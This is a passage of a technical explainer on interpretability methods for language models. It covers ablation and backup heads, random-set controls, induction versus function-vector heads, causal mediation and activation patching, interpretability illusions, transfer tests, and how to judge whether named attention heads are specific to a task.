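Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu think that the relaxing of an existing opposition explains much more. In *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026), they asked four models whether statements were true or false, and found one or two neurons in each that carried just over half of the effect on the verdict. They then varied the signal from these neurons gradually instead of deleting it. On their scale λ, a value of 1 is the normal signal, 0 is a midpoint with no information about truth, and −1 is the signal for the opposite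 verdict. A spare that switches on in an emergency should stay flat until the signal gets weak enough and then rise. A component that always responds to the signal should follow a straight line:

contribution to the verdict = own + γλ

"Own" is the part that doesn't depend on the signal, and γ is the strength of the response. Of 81 later units that the signal could reach, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero. The slope was negative for 52 of them, so their support for the verdict grew as the signal weakened. Lines fitted at three values of λ predicted the results at intermediate values fairly well.

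Ahmad and colleagues conclude that nothing switches on after an ablation. Their main evidence comes from one task with a one-word answer, but seven of the ten heads they could test in the indirect-object circuit also fitted the rule, all with negative slopes. Gong and colleagues report figures that fit a gradual response rather well, although they call the backup heads dormant. The backups already contributed 0.57 in the intact model, and their contribution grew as more name movers were removed.

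The scale λ also helps explain why the standard methods disagree. Zero, mean and resampling ablation each set the signal to some value of λ, but the experimenter does not choose that value and it varies from prompt to prompt, so one replacement may remove the signal while another reverses it.

*When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) breaks down the repair that follows ablation of heads that retrieve information from earlier in the text. With ten such heads ablated in GPT-2 XL, the repair came to 0.97 logits. Weaker copy suppression and normalisation explained some of it, but 0.51 came from the remaining heads and MLP blocks. This share is called the "backup response", but it is a remainder and could include spare heads as well as components that always opposed the ablated ones. Whatever the mechanism, a small drop after ablation shows that the model can work without a component, but not how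 much the model normally uses that component.

### Random sets as a control

The opposite error is to read too much into a large drop. Later components depend on earlier ones, so removing enough components of any kind will damage the model's performance. If a researcher removes twenty "grammar heads" and a grammar score falls by 15 points, that is little evidence that those heads are special to grammar until the researcher compares it with the drop from removing twenty other heads.

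The usual control is to ablate a random set of components of the same number and type. For twenty heads, the experimenter picks twenty others at random, replaces their outputs in the same way, and scores the model on the same prompts. Comparing heads with neurons would be unfair because a head's output is usually a much larger part of the residual stream. Depth can matter too, because an early head's output feeds into more of the model than a late one's.

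A comparison with randomly chosen heads should use more than one random set. After removing the name movers, Gong and colleagues held various sets of eight heads at their normal outputs. Holding the eight heads that their method selected eliminated 0.90 of the logit difference, with a spread of 0.07. Holding random sets of eight eliminated 0.27 on average, but with a spread of 0.37, so a single random set could have looked nearly as important as the selected heads, or not important at all.

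They also used a stricter control to test whether the backups respond to losing the name movers in particular or to damage in general. From 5,000 random sets of three heads, they kept the 16 most similar to the name movers in depth and in how much their removal harmed the task and shifted the model's output. When they removed these sets instead, the search for backups did no better than guessing. This shows that the backups' response depends on which heads are missing. It can't show that the name movers are necessary, because the control sets were chosen to do about the same damage.

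### Do induction heads drive in-context learning?

*In-context learning* is a model's ability to learn a task from its prompt without changing its weights. For example, after a few lines that pair English words with French ones, a model will translate the next word. Olsson and colleagues proposed that induction heads are the main mechanism for in-context learning. The heads formed during training at about the time in-context learning improved, and ablating them in small models made in-context learning worse.

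In *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, Yin and Steinhardt (2025) compared induction heads with *function-vector heads*, whose output represents the task itself, such as "translate into French". To find function-vector heads, they gave a model examples with shuffled answers, so that the task was no longer clear, and inserted a head's average output from prompts with correct answers. They scored each head by how much this raised the probability of the right answer.

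They tested 12 models from the Pythia, GPT-2 and Llama 2 families, with between 70 million and 7 billion parameters. They used 26 of their 45 tasks to find the function-vector heads and the other 19 to measure accuracy. Each task had 100 test prompts, each containing ten worked examples and a new question. They removed between 1 and 20 per cent of a model's heads by mean ablation, starting with the highest-scoring heads, and compared the result with that of removing the same number of random heads.

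Removing induction heads did more harm than removing random ones, as the older claim predicts, but removing function-vector heads did even more harm. The top 2 per cent of heads by each score had no members in common in seven of the models, and overlapped by 5 to 15 per cent in the rest. But a typical function-vector head had a higher induction score than 90 to 95 per cent of all heads, so a researcher who removes many induction heads will also remove some function-vector heads.

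Yin and Steinhardt controlled for this by sparing the top 2 per cent of function-vector heads when they removed induction heads, and sparing the top 2 per cent of induction heads when they removed function-vector heads. In models with more than a billion parameters, removing induction heads now did about as much harm as removing random heads. Removing function-vector heads still did serious harm, and the gap between the two effects widened with model size. In the smallest model, the two kinds of head mattered about equally. Zero ablation and random replacements led to the same conclusions.

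If the function-vector heads acted as a backup for the induction heads, that could explain why removing the induction heads did so little. But the two groups can't be interchangeable, because the induction heads did not make up for the loss of the function-vector heads.

The older claim still holds for the quantity that Olsson and colleagues measured. They compared how well a model predicts the 500th token of a text with how well it predicts the 50th, which reflects how much it gains from a longer context. In models above 345 million parameters, removing induction heads reduced this gain more than removing function-vector heads did, although the difference shrank in larger models. So induction heads help a model use a long text, but the larger models barely need the pure induction heads to learn a task from examples. The two claims seemed to conflict largely because researchers called both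 abilities "in-context learning".

Induction heads may still matter for how the ability develops. In the Pythia models, they appeared after about 1,000 of 143,000 training steps, and function-vector heads appeared after about 16,000. Many function-vector heads started out as induction heads. Yin and Steinhardt suspect that the simpler induction mechanism helps the model learn the function-vector mechanism. Ablating heads in a finished model can't test this, so they suggest removing induction heads during training.

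### Dead salmon and random networks

In 2009, researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found brain regions that seemed to respond. The researchers had tested many small regions without correcting for the number of tests, so some appeared active by chance. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that research on neural networks has the same weakness. It collects cases in which established methods, including the search for circuits, gave plausible explanations of networks that had random weights and had learned nothing.

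One of its own experiments uses a *probe*, a simple classifier trained to predict some property from a model's activations. Probes on every layer of BERT could tell positive film reviews from negative ones much better than chance. But no layer of the trained model gave significantly better results than 100 copies of BERT with random weights. When the probes identified parts of speech, such as noun and verb, only the trained model's middle layers gave significantly better results than the random copies.

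The probes succeed on random networks because the words of a review already indicate much of its tone, and random layers preserve some of that information. The probe's accuracy is therefore poor evidence that BERT learned to represent sentiment during training, though it may still have done so. By contrast, probes for the latitude and longitude of places did clearly better on the final layers of Pythia-160M than on versions of the model with random layers.

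To test a result against chance, a researcher repeats the whole analysis on many systems that lack the supposed mechanism and counts how often they do at least as well:

p = (1 + number of random results at least as large as the real one) / (1 + number of random results)

A small p means chance rarely produces such a result. With 20 random results, the smallest possible p is 1/21, or about 0.048, just below the conventional threshold of 0.05. With 100, it is about 0.01.

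A network with random weights is often a poor comparison for ablation, because it can't do the task and so has no accuracy to lose. Random sets of components from the trained model are more useful, and the same formula applies to them. But the comparison should use prompts that weren't used to choose the components. If a researcher searches a thousand heads for the five whose removal does the most harm, removing those five will do more harm than removing random sets on the prompts used for the search, partly through luck. Bair and colleagues avoided this problem by testing their math heads on new questions.

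Passing such a test still doesn't single out one explanation. In an example from *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, a tiny network copies its input, 0 or 1, to two nodes, A and B, and outputs 1 if either node is 1. Setting either node to 0 on its own doesn't change the output. One researcher could therefore report that A alone produces the output and another that B does, and both circuits would reproduce the network's behaviour perfectly. Setting A to 1 when the input is 0 changes the output to 1, which the explanation based on B alone fails to predict. Doing the same with B rules out the other explanation and shows that both nodes matter.

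Ablation can show clearly that a component matters without showing what it does. In Wang and colleagues' experiments, the first MLP block of GPT-2 small was the only MLP block whose removal on its own spoiled the indirect-object task. Calling it the "indirect-object block" would still be a mistake, because every later layer receives its output. The model might fail without it because the block recognises names, marks grammatical roles, or prepares every token for the layers above. The score would drop by the same amount in each case, but in the last, removing the block would probably harm almost every other task as well.

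## Mediation and transfer: what moving an activation shows

Ablating the first MLP block of GPT-2 small impairs the model's performance on the indirect-object task, but doesn't show what information the block passes on. To test whether a component carries a particular piece of information, an experimenter has to change that information and see whether the change reaches the output through the component. If it does, the component *mediates* the change.

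The concepts for measuring mediation come from research on cause and effect in fields such as medicine. *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP* (Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues, 2020) applied them to language models, drawing on a 2001 paper by Pearl. In one of Pearl's examples, a drug causes headaches, and patients take aspirin for them. The aspirin also affects the disease, so the drug acts on the disease both directly and through the aspirin, which is called the *mediator*. In a language model, the prompt corresponds to the drug, the output to the patient's health, and a component to the aspirin. A doctor can't observe the same patient both with and without the drug, but an experimenter can run a model on the same sentence under any combination of conditions.

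### Total, direct and indirect effects

Let P be the prompt "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", and let P′ be the same prompt with Mary as the giver, so that the right answer becomes "John". Let Y(prompt, source) be the logit difference, Mary minus John, when the model reads the prompt but one head has the activation it would have on the source. Then:

total effect = Y(P′, P′) − Y(P, P)

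indirect effect = Y(P, P′) − Y(P, P)

direct effect = Y(P′, P) − Y(P, P)

The indirect effect is the change that passes through the head, and the direct effect is the change that reaches the output by every other route while the head keeps its original activation. Rushing and Nanda measured a different "direct effect", which concerns only the head's own output.

Here are some invented numbers for the four possible runs:

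| Prompt | Head's activation from | Logit difference |
|---|---|---|
| P | P | 3 |
| P′ | P′ | −3 |
| P | P′ | 1 |
| P′ | P | −1.5 |

The total effect is −3 − 3 = −6, the indirect effect is 1 − 3 = −2, and the direct effect is −1.5 − 3 = −4.5. The direct and indirect effects add up to −6.5 rather than −6, even though the change must pass either through the head or around it.

The reason is that the head's influence depends on the rest of the model. Switching its activation lowers the score by 2 when everything else reflects P (from 3 to 1), but by only 1.5 when everything else reflects P′ (from −1.5 to −3). The difference of 0.5 is an *interaction*:

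total = direct + indirect + interaction

−6 = −4.5 − 2 + 0.5

Layer normalisation could produce an interaction like this, and so could another head that carries the same signal. The effects add up exactly only if switching the head changes the score by the same amount in both settings.

Vig and colleagues used these definitions to study gender stereotypes. After "The nurse said that", a model gave "he" a probability of 3.1 per cent and "she" 22.4 per cent, a ratio of about 0.14. When they replaced "nurse" with "man", the ratio rose to 13.1. They measured effects as proportional changes in this ratio, so the total effect was 13.1/0.14 − 1, or about 93.

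To study attention heads, Vig and colleagues used longer sentences in which a pronoun could refer to either of two people. Switching ten heads of GPT-2 small had as much effect as switching all 144. The direct and indirect effects nearly added up to the total effect, which the researchers call surprising for such a non-linear model.

Neurons behaved differently. On sentences about professions, the effects of switching GPT-2 small's neurons one at a time summed to 4.0, but switching them all together had an effect of 112.3. Vig and colleagues conclude that neurons reinforce one another, but part of the gap may come from their measure, which is based on a ratio of probabilities. Contributions that add in the logits multiply in this ratio. If 100 neurons each raised the ratio by 4 per cent, their separate effects would sum to 4, but together they would multiply the ratio by about 50 without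 interacting in the logits. This is a good reason to measure mediation with the logit difference.

### Patching in both directions

Activation patching measures these quantities and works in either direction. Moving the head's activation from P′ into a run on P, called *noising*, lowers the invented score from 3 to 1, a third of the total effect. Moving its activation from P into a run on P′, called *denoising*, raises the score from −3 to −1.5, a quarter of the total. The denoising run also gives the direct effect, so each direction of patching gives one of the two effects.

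With real components, the two directions can differ much more than this. If either of two heads is enough, noising one changes nothing, but denoising one restores the whole score. If both heads are necessary, noising one ruins the score, and denoising one restores none of it. An experimenter who patches in only one direction could therefore report that a head carries all of the signal or none of it, depending on the direction chosen.

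Patching every head takes thousands of runs per pair of prompts in a large model. *Attribution patching* estimates the results instead:

estimated effect = (new activation − original activation) · (gradient of the score)

The gradient is the rate at which the score changes as the activation starts to move, and one backward pass gives it for every component. The estimate assumes that this rate stays the same all the way to the new activation. This assumption fails when, for example, a head already puts nearly all its attention on one token, because a small change then has almost no effect but a large change may have a large one. *Whose Effect Is It?* (Tanyel and Ayvaz, 2026) analysed the error at the last state before the output, for test sets that include each pair of prompts in both orders. Taking the gradient halfway between the two activations, rather than at the original one, roughly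 halves the error and reverses its sign. Attribution patching is most useful for shortlisting components to patch properly.

### What the altered prompt tests

An indirect effect is specific to the change made in the prompt. In the indirect-object circuit, for example, suppose the altered prompt has new names, such as "When Alice and Bob went to the store, Bob gave a drink to". A name mover head's output on this prompt carries "Alice". Patching that output into the original run weakens the original answer, "Mary", so the head looks like a component that handles names.

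Suppose the altered prompt keeps the same names but reverses their order, as in "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to". The answer is still "Mary", so the name mover's output should hardly differ, and patching it should have little effect. But the head's query, which determines where it attends, contains a signal about which position to avoid. Patching only the query should make the head attend to John, which would make it look like a position component.

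Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, ran the experiment with reversed names on the residual stream. At the final word, after the S-inhibition heads and before the name movers, they exchanged the stream between sentences that differed only in the order of the names. On average the logit difference fell by 123.6 per cent, so the model now leaned towards the wrong name. Reversing the names in the whole prompt has almost no effect, because "Mary" is right in either order. Exchanging only the stream does have an effect, because the signal to avoid the second name is correct in only one of the two sentences.

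The total effect is close to zero, although the direct and indirect effects are both large and negative. An experimenter who measured only the total effect would conclude that the order of the names doesn't affect the model.

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, traced position and name separately through the same circuit. Head 9 of layer 9, the strongest name mover, contributed more than any other head in its layer both to the position signal going into the queries and to the correct name coming out. So this head could fairly be called a "position component" or a "name component", depending on where one patches it and with what contrast. Neither label describes the whole layer, since Wu and colleagues needed up to 11 heads together to recover the name about as well as from the full layer.

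None of these experiments could detect a constant signal that a name comes next, because the prompts share it. Ablation might reveal it.

### Dormant pathways

Since one activation can carry several kinds of information, researchers often patch a single direction of it and leave the rest alone. If b is the original activation, a is the activation from the other prompt, and v is a direction of length one, then:

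patched activation = b + (a·v − b·v) v

*Distributed alignment search* finds the direction v by training, adjusting it until the patch changes the output as the researcher's hypothesis predicts. Makelov and colleagues argue that this can produce a direction the model doesn't normally use, and they built a tiny network to show how.

The network takes a number x and computes three hidden values, (x, 0, x). Its output is 0 times the first value, plus 2 times the second, plus 1 times the third, which equals x and comes entirely from the third value. The first value varies with the input but has no effect on the output, so it is *disconnected*. The second would affect the output if it changed, but it is always 0, so it is *dormant*.

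Now we patch from an input of 5 into a run on 1, along the direction halfway between the first two hidden values. The hidden values change from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1), and the output becomes 0 × 3 + 2 × 2 + 1 × 1 = 5. The patch succeeds fully without changing the hidden value that carries x. It uses variation in the disconnected value to raise the dormant one to a level it never reaches on real inputs.

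Makelov and colleagues then looked for the same thing in GPT-2 small. They chose the MLP block of layer 8, which contributes little to the indirect-object task, and trained a direction among its neurons to carry the order of the names. An MLP block in this model has 3,072 neurons but writes to a stream of only 768 dimensions, so at least three quarters of the dimensions of neuron activity are disconnected from the block's output. Patching the trained direction reduced the logit difference by 46.7 per cent, while patching the entire block increased it by 8 per cent. Removing the disconnected part of the direction should make no difference if the model uses the direction, but after this change, patching reduced the logit difference by only 13.5 per cent.

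Wu and colleagues, who include the developers of distributed alignment search, reject the word "illusion". They see such a direction as a fact about the network's geometry, and think well-supported cases would be interesting evidence of hidden causal structure. They also object to the test. In the tiny network, they removed the disconnected part from the direction of the third hidden value, which everyone agrees is the right one. Patching what was left moved the output only from 1 to 1.8, a fifth of the way to 5, so the right direction would also count as an illusion. By the same calculation, the supposedly illusory direction moves the output further, to 2.6. The test therefore can't distinguish good directions from bad ones in the example meant to explain it.

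The result in the tiny network doesn't show that the test fails in GPT-2. Makelov and colleagues acknowledge that the distinction is artificial there, because rotating the three hidden values would swap the roles of the directions. In a real transformer, such a rotation would have to mix the activations of separate components.

Wu and colleagues also object that the evidence is weak. The trained MLP direction made the model prefer the wrong name in only 4.2 per cent of cases, which they interpret as a failure to find anything. The logit difference can fall by a large fraction while the model's output barely changes. If the probability of the right name drops from 0.505 to 0.5025, for instance, the logit difference falls by about half. Makelov and colleagues had already argued that several components usually share a signal, so one that reliably removes nearly half of the logit difference matters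 even if it rarely changes the answer alone.

Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026) make part of this dispute measurable by comparing each trained direction with a patch of the whole state at the same place, which involves no training. To a first approximation, the effects of perpendicular parts of a state add up to the effect of the whole, so one part can have a larger effect than the whole only if the rest pushes the output back. Training that rewards a larger effect will find such a part if it exists. On film-review prompts, directions trained in the last state before the output of six small models had 2.0 to 4.8 times the effect of copying the whole state. Most of the excess disappeared when they instead trained directions to match the effect of changing the whole prompt.

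Patching the MLP direction in GPT-2 has a clearly larger effect than patching its whole block, 46.7 per cent against −8, so most of that effect is not one the block itself produces when the names change order. But comparing sizes can't identify every false direction. In the tiny network, patching all three hidden values gives an output of 5, the same as patching the false direction. A direction can also have a larger effect than the whole state without being false. Makelov and colleagues trained a direction in the residual stream and confirmed by other experiments that the model uses it, yet patching it reduced the logit difference by 140.7 per cent, compared with 123.6 for the whole stream. Anyone naming a direction should report the effect of patching the whole state as well, and needs further evidence that the model uses that direction on ordinary inputs.

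### Activations that carry a task with them

Mediation experiments usually compare two closely matched prompts. A name such as "addition head" suggests the stronger claim that the head's activation would mean "add" in other prompts too. *Transfer* means that a component's activation keeps its supposed function when moved into a different prompt.

The best-known successes are *function vectors*, which come from function-vector heads. Yin and Steinhardt identified these heads using the *causal indirect effect*, a score from *Function Vectors in Large Language Models* (2023). The score measures how much inserting a head's average output into prompts with shuffled answers raises the probability of the right answer.

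In GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters, the 2023 study selected the ten heads with the largest effects across many tasks. Most were in the early-middle layers. A task's function vector is the sum of the ten heads' average outputs for that task. As Yin and Steinhardt describe, researchers can add this vector to the model's computation to reproduce the effect of worked examples of the task.

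The same ten heads serve many tasks, and only the content of the vector changes, so a name such as "antonym" should be given to the vector rather than to any of the heads. The study's hypothesis is that the heads transport information about which task the examples demonstrate.

That name is too broad even for the vector. In *Causality ≠ Invariance*, Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson (2026) extracted function vectors for seven concepts, including antonyms, synonyms and plurals, from two sizes each of Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. They presented each concept through open questions in English, open questions in another language, and multiple-choice questions in English. Two function vectors for the same concept were nearly perpendicular when one came from open questions and the other from multiple choice.

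They then tried the vectors on prompts that mixed examples of two tasks, such as antonyms and translation into French. Each vector carried over the format of its source prompts along with the concept. Without a vector, Llama 3.1 70B gave the French translation of "salty" a higher probability than the antonym "sweet", which got 2 per cent. An antonym vector from English open questions raised the probability of "sweet" by 56 percentage points. The antonym vector from French prompts mainly raised the probability of the beginnings of French words. The one from multiple-choice prompts raised the probability of an opening bracket by 53 points, because answers in that format start with a bracket.

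Opiełka and colleagues also searched for heads that represent a concept in the same way whatever the format. For each head, they measured how similar its outputs were for every pair among 1,050 prompts, and ranked the heads by how well this similarity tracked a shared concept. They compared this ranking with the ranking by causal indirect effect:

| Model | Shared heads in top 5 | Shared in top 20 | Shared in top 100 |
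|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0 | 1 | 28 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0 | 0 | 6 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0 | 4 | 39 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 0 | 1 | 13 |

The heads that do most to produce the answer are therefore mostly different from those that represent the concept most consistently. Opiełka and colleagues call the sum of the consistent heads' outputs a *concept vector*. In the "salty" example, concept vectors raised "sweet" by 49, 54 and 35 points for the three formats. They usually had smaller effects than function vectors from a matching format, and they did almost nothing in prompts without examples of the task.

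Opiełka and colleagues suggest that the consistent heads might detect the concept and pass it to the heads that act on it, or might be a separate backup. Nobody has yet tested which explanation is right. A researcher looking for a model's "antonym heads" would get one list by asking which heads represent antonyms and another by asking which heads make the model produce them.

### A stress test for named heads

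Function vectors come from heads that researchers selected because their outputs carry over to other prompts. Most functional names rest on weaker evidence. Quirke (2026), in *Necessary, Decodable, and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable*, tested whether heads that pass the usual experiments also pass a test of transfer. The study used three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, from the Qwen, Llama and Mistral families, and five kinds of computation: arithmetic, comparing numbers, properties of digits, dates, and clock times. Quirke arranged the evidence as a ladder:

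- *Necessity*: ablating the head damages the task.
- *Decodability*: a probe can read information about the task from the head's activation.
- *Same-prompt repair*: restoring the head's own activation after ablation undoes the damage.
- *Transfer*: moving the activation into another prompt changes which computation the model performs.

Probes identified the kind of computation with 76 to 93 per cent accuracy from the combined outputs of the five heads selected for each task. But randomly chosen heads from the same layers separated the kinds of computation as well or better. A probe's success is therefore weak evidence about what the model itself does, as it was with the probes on BERT.

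Same-prompt repair is more informative because it shows when a head matters. Quirke set a head's output to zero everywhere, then restored it either at the words of the prompt or at the words of the answer:

repair = (damage undone by restoring) / (damage done by ablating)

For the most important arithmetic head in Qwen, restoring the activation at the answer positions repaired all of the damage, while restoring it at the prompt positions repaired 2 per cent. This head helps produce the answer after the model has read the question, so it is a poor candidate for the part that selects the operation.

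L0H0, the first head of Qwen's first layer, matters for clock times and was a much better candidate. Restoring it at the prompt positions repaired 82% of the damage, compared with 6% at the answer positions. The head therefore acts mostly while the model processes the question, when the model would have to determine whether to add or subtract.

Quirke then took the head's activation from a prompt that asked for the time some hours *after* a given time and put it into a prompt that asked for the time some hours *before*. If the activation carried "add", this should have made the answer to the addition question more likely. The log-probability of that answer rose by 1.209, making it about 3.4 times as likely.

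A second test casts doubt on this apparent transfer. Quirke also transplanted activations from prompts that asked for the *same* computation as the target, in different surroundings. These activations could not introduce a new operation, yet the log-probability of the source prompt's answer rose by 1.338, making that answer about 3.8 times as likely. Irrelevant answers in the right format also became more likely. The activation had carried general information about the source prompt, with no sign of a specific instruction to add. This is less surprising because the head is in the first layer, where it reads token vectors that no other layer has processed, so its output mostly reflects which words the prompt contains.

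Other heads that could repair damage in their own prompt did no better at transfer:

| Model and task | Head | Repair in the same prompt | Change in log-probability of the source answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, clock times | L0H0 | 0.82 | +1.209 |
| Llama, digits | L0H5 | 1.00 | +0.001 |
| Llama, comparison | L8H11 | 0.95 | −0.21 |
| Llama, comparison | L6H4 | 1.04 | −0.02 |
| Mistral, dates | L25H12 | 1.02 | +0.001 |
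| Mistral, comparison | L8H1 | 0.95 | +0.126 |

Mistral's comparison head was the only other case with a noticeable rise, and a control again matched the effect. The Mistral date head shows the gap between repair and transfer most clearly. Its activation repairs essentially all of the damage in its own prompt but has no effect in another prompt.

A test that never succeeds might just be insensitive, so Quirke checked that the method could detect transfer when it exists. Adding a function vector to Qwen raised its success on a comparison task from 0.267 to 0.800 when the prompt left the task open. When the prompt asked for a different comparison, the vector had no effect, and success stayed at zero. Quirke also trained three copies of a tiny transformer to add and subtract. One copy developed a compact internal signal for the operation, and changing that signal made the copy perform the other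 operation 94 per cent of the time, compared with 33 per cent for the strongest control. The other two copies did not develop a strong signal, so Quirke could not use them to test the method.

These checks don't show that the method would detect a portable instruction carried by an attention head in a 7-billion-parameter model. The function vector test shows that the method can supply a missing instruction, but in the experiments on heads it had to override an existing one. The tiny transformer shows that overriding is possible, though the test used a direction in the residual stream, in one copy of a toy model.

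The study has other limits. Quirke, its only author, ran the full test with controls on about 8 of the 15 combinations of model and task, with 25 questions for each kind of computation. Most of the transfer results for heads have no confidence intervals. The instruction to add may be in an MLP block or spread over many heads. Quirke emphasises that even when a computation fails to transfer from these heads, another part of the model may carry it in a portable form.

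Some of Quirke's transplants may have failed because each used head activations from a single source prompt, and those activations also carried that prompt's particular words and numbers. A function vector is an average over many prompts and several heads, which cancels most of what is peculiar to any single prompt. Averaging the activations of L0H0 over many addition prompts might leave a cleaner signal, if there is one.

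In a further experiment on Qwen, however, averaging alone was not enough. Quirke computed an average direction that separated addition from subtraction in questions of the form (a ± b) × c, and added it to the residual stream as the model answered. A probe could easily read the operation from this direction, but in 32 trials each way the model never gave the answer that the other operation would have produced. The true success rate could still be as high as about 11 per cent, and in one of the two sets of trials the intervention barely affected the model.

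## Specificity: whether removal harms only the named capability

The name "math heads" implies that a model needs these heads for mathematics and needs them much less for anything else. If removing them lowers the model's mathematics score, that supports only the first claim, since the model may have become worse at everything, as GPT-2 small probably would without its first MLP block. A component has *specificity* if removing it damages the named ability much more than other abilities. Measuring specificity requires testing those other abilities, and the result depends heavily on which ones the experimenter chooses.

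### A table of removals

Suppose a researcher has found a set of heads for each of three tasks. The researcher removes one set at a time, tests the model on all three tasks, and records how many percentage points of accuracy it loses. Here are some invented numbers:

| Heads removed | Arithmetic | Translation | Rhyming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic heads | 40 | 5 | 30 |
| Translation heads | 10 | 30 | 35 |
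| Rhyming heads | 6 | 5 | 40 |

Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, summarise such a table with the *specificity gap*, which they calculate for each task:

specificity gap = (drop from removing the task's own set) − (mean drop from removing the other tasks' sets)

For arithmetic, the gap is 40 − (10 + 6)/2 = 32. For translation it is 30 − (5 + 5)/2 = 25, and for rhyming it is 40 − (30 + 35)/2 = 7.5. A gap near zero means removing other tasks' heads lowers performance on a task about as much as removing its own.

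The gap compares numbers within a column, but a functional name is a claim about a row, which shows how removing one set of heads affects every task. Removing the rhyming heads hardly affects arithmetic or translation, so "rhyming heads" seems a good name. Rhyming has the smallest gap only because performance on it drops whichever heads are removed. Comparing along the row instead gives 40 − (6 + 5)/2 = 34.5. Translation has a gap of 25, but the difference along the row for the translation heads is only 30 − (10 + 35)/2 = 7.5, because removing them also badly harms rhyming. The average over all three tasks is 21.5 with either comparison, so the choice between them matters only for judging a particular name.

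How far accuracy can fall also depends on how high it was before the removal. In Li and Subramani's experiments, Gemma 2 2B Instruct solved every indirect-object problem but only 57 per cent of the true-or-false logic problems, where guessing would get about half right. Removing a part could therefore lower accuracy by 100 points on the first task but by only a few on the second, unless the model stopped giving valid answers.

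### Single and double dissociation

In the invented table, removing the arithmetic heads harms arithmetic much more than translation. This is a *single dissociation*, and it may arise only because arithmetic is the more fragile task, so that any damage affects it first. A *double dissociation* adds another set of components with the opposite pattern. Here, removing the translation heads lowers translation by 30 points and arithmetic by 10. Fragility alone can't explain both results. Translation and rhyming show only a single dissociation, because removing either task's set of components harms rhyming more than translation.

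Feucht, Todd and colleagues (2025), in *The Dual-Route Model of Induction*, report a double dissociation between two ways of copying. An ordinary induction head copies one token at a time. This works for nonsense strings but is less suited to translation, where a word and its equivalent may have different numbers of tokens. The researchers therefore searched four models with about 7 or 8 billion parameters for heads that copy whole words.

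Their test used a passage of random tokens followed by a multi-token word, such as "waxwing", which one tokeniser splits into "w", "ax" and "wing". The passage then began again. Just before the word was due to reappear, they patched in one head's activation and measured whether "ax", the token after next, became more likely. A head that passes this test probably carries the whole word, and they call it a *concept induction head*. To find *token induction heads*, they measured the effect on the next token of a random sequence.

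They then mean-ablated the highest-scoring heads of each kind and had the model continue a list of ten words with their translations, synonyms or antonyms, or copy the list. In Llama 2 7B, removing concept heads damaged translation, synonyms and antonyms but left the copying of nonsense intact. Removing token heads had the opposite effect. The model could still copy a list of English words whichever kind was removed, because it can copy real words with either kind of head. An experimenter who tested only English words would have concluded that neither kind matters for copying.

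The errors also fit the heads' names. With 32 token heads removed, Llama 2 7B paraphrased a sentence it would normally have repeated word for word. Feucht and colleagues compare this to deep dyslexia, which results from brain injury. One patient with the condition read the word "canary" as "parrot".

The separation is less clean in other models. In Pythia-6.9B, removing token heads also damaged translation, synonyms and antonyms, which leaves only a single dissociation. Feucht and colleagues have no good explanation, but they note that Pythia trained on 0.3 trillion tokens and the other models on at least 2 trillion, so its two kinds of copying may not yet be fully separate. In OLMo 2 7B, removing concept heads damaged the copying of nonsense. Even in Llama 2, removing concept heads harmed translation less when each French word was a single token, which makes sense because copying the token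 is then nearly the same as copying the word.

### Transistors that only one game needs

Even a perfect double dissociation can be a poor guide to function. *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* (Jonas and Kording, 2017) applied neuroscience methods to a processor that engineers already understand completely, the 3,510-transistor chip in an early Atari games console. Using a simulation of the chip, Jonas and Kording disabled the transistors one at a time and checked whether the chip could still start each of three games: Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall.

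Disabling a transistor had no effect in 1,565 cases and stopped all three games in 1,560. In the remaining few hundred cases, it stopped only one or two games. A transistor whose removal stops only Donkey Kong and another whose removal stops only Space Invaders form a double dissociation about as clean as an experiment can produce, because the simulation has no noise and each removal is exact.

Jonas and Kording consider it grossly misleading to call a transistor a "Donkey Kong transistor" because Donkey Kong is the only one of the three games that fails without it. A transistor carries out a simple function, such as part of adding two binary digits. Donkey Kong may need a particular transistor because its program uses an instruction that the other two programs don't, and any fourth game that used the instruction would need the transistor too. Jonas and Kording suggest that the experiment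 would have been more informative if the processor had repeated a single operation, such as the same sum at every step, instead of running a whole game.

The comparison with language models is limited because the rules of Donkey Kong are in the game's software. The processor can run any program, so no transistor could have been specialised for that game. A language model's abilities are in its weights, so a head could be specialised for arithmetic. The processor example shows that a dissociation doesn't prove specialisation, but it is no evidence that specialisation is rare in language models. The remedy it suggests is to test other tasks that share an operation with the named one.

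### Heads that serve one ability, and heads that serve most

The clearest published cases of specificity among attention heads come from Bair and colleagues. Apart from the math heads, they searched for heads that serve coding, swearing and rhyming, in six Llama and Qwen models with 1 to 14 billion parameters. For each ability, they set the outputs of five heads to zero. They also measured a general score, the average of four benchmarks that test common sense, reading comprehension, science and academic knowledge. Some of the results, in percentage points lost:

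| Model | Ability | Loss on the ability | Loss on the general score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | School maths | 40.6 | 1.0 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | School maths | 60.5 | 1.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Coding | 11.7 | 0.7 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | Coding | 49.0 | 1.8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Swearing | 80.0 | 0.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Rhyming | 18.3 | 2.7 |

Removing five heads caused a loss of 60 points in one area and 1 point elsewhere, which is striking. But some of the figures are unstable. In Qwen 2.5 14B, the average loss on swearing was 32.6 points, with a standard deviation of 30.2 over three runs of the search.

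The general score is also a limited comparison because all four of its benchmarks ask the model to choose between given answers, whereas coding, swearing and rhyming require it to write. A head that matters for writing in general would therefore look specific to whichever of these abilities an experimenter tested. This objection is weaker for the math heads, because removing them did even more damage on arithmetic questions with given answers.

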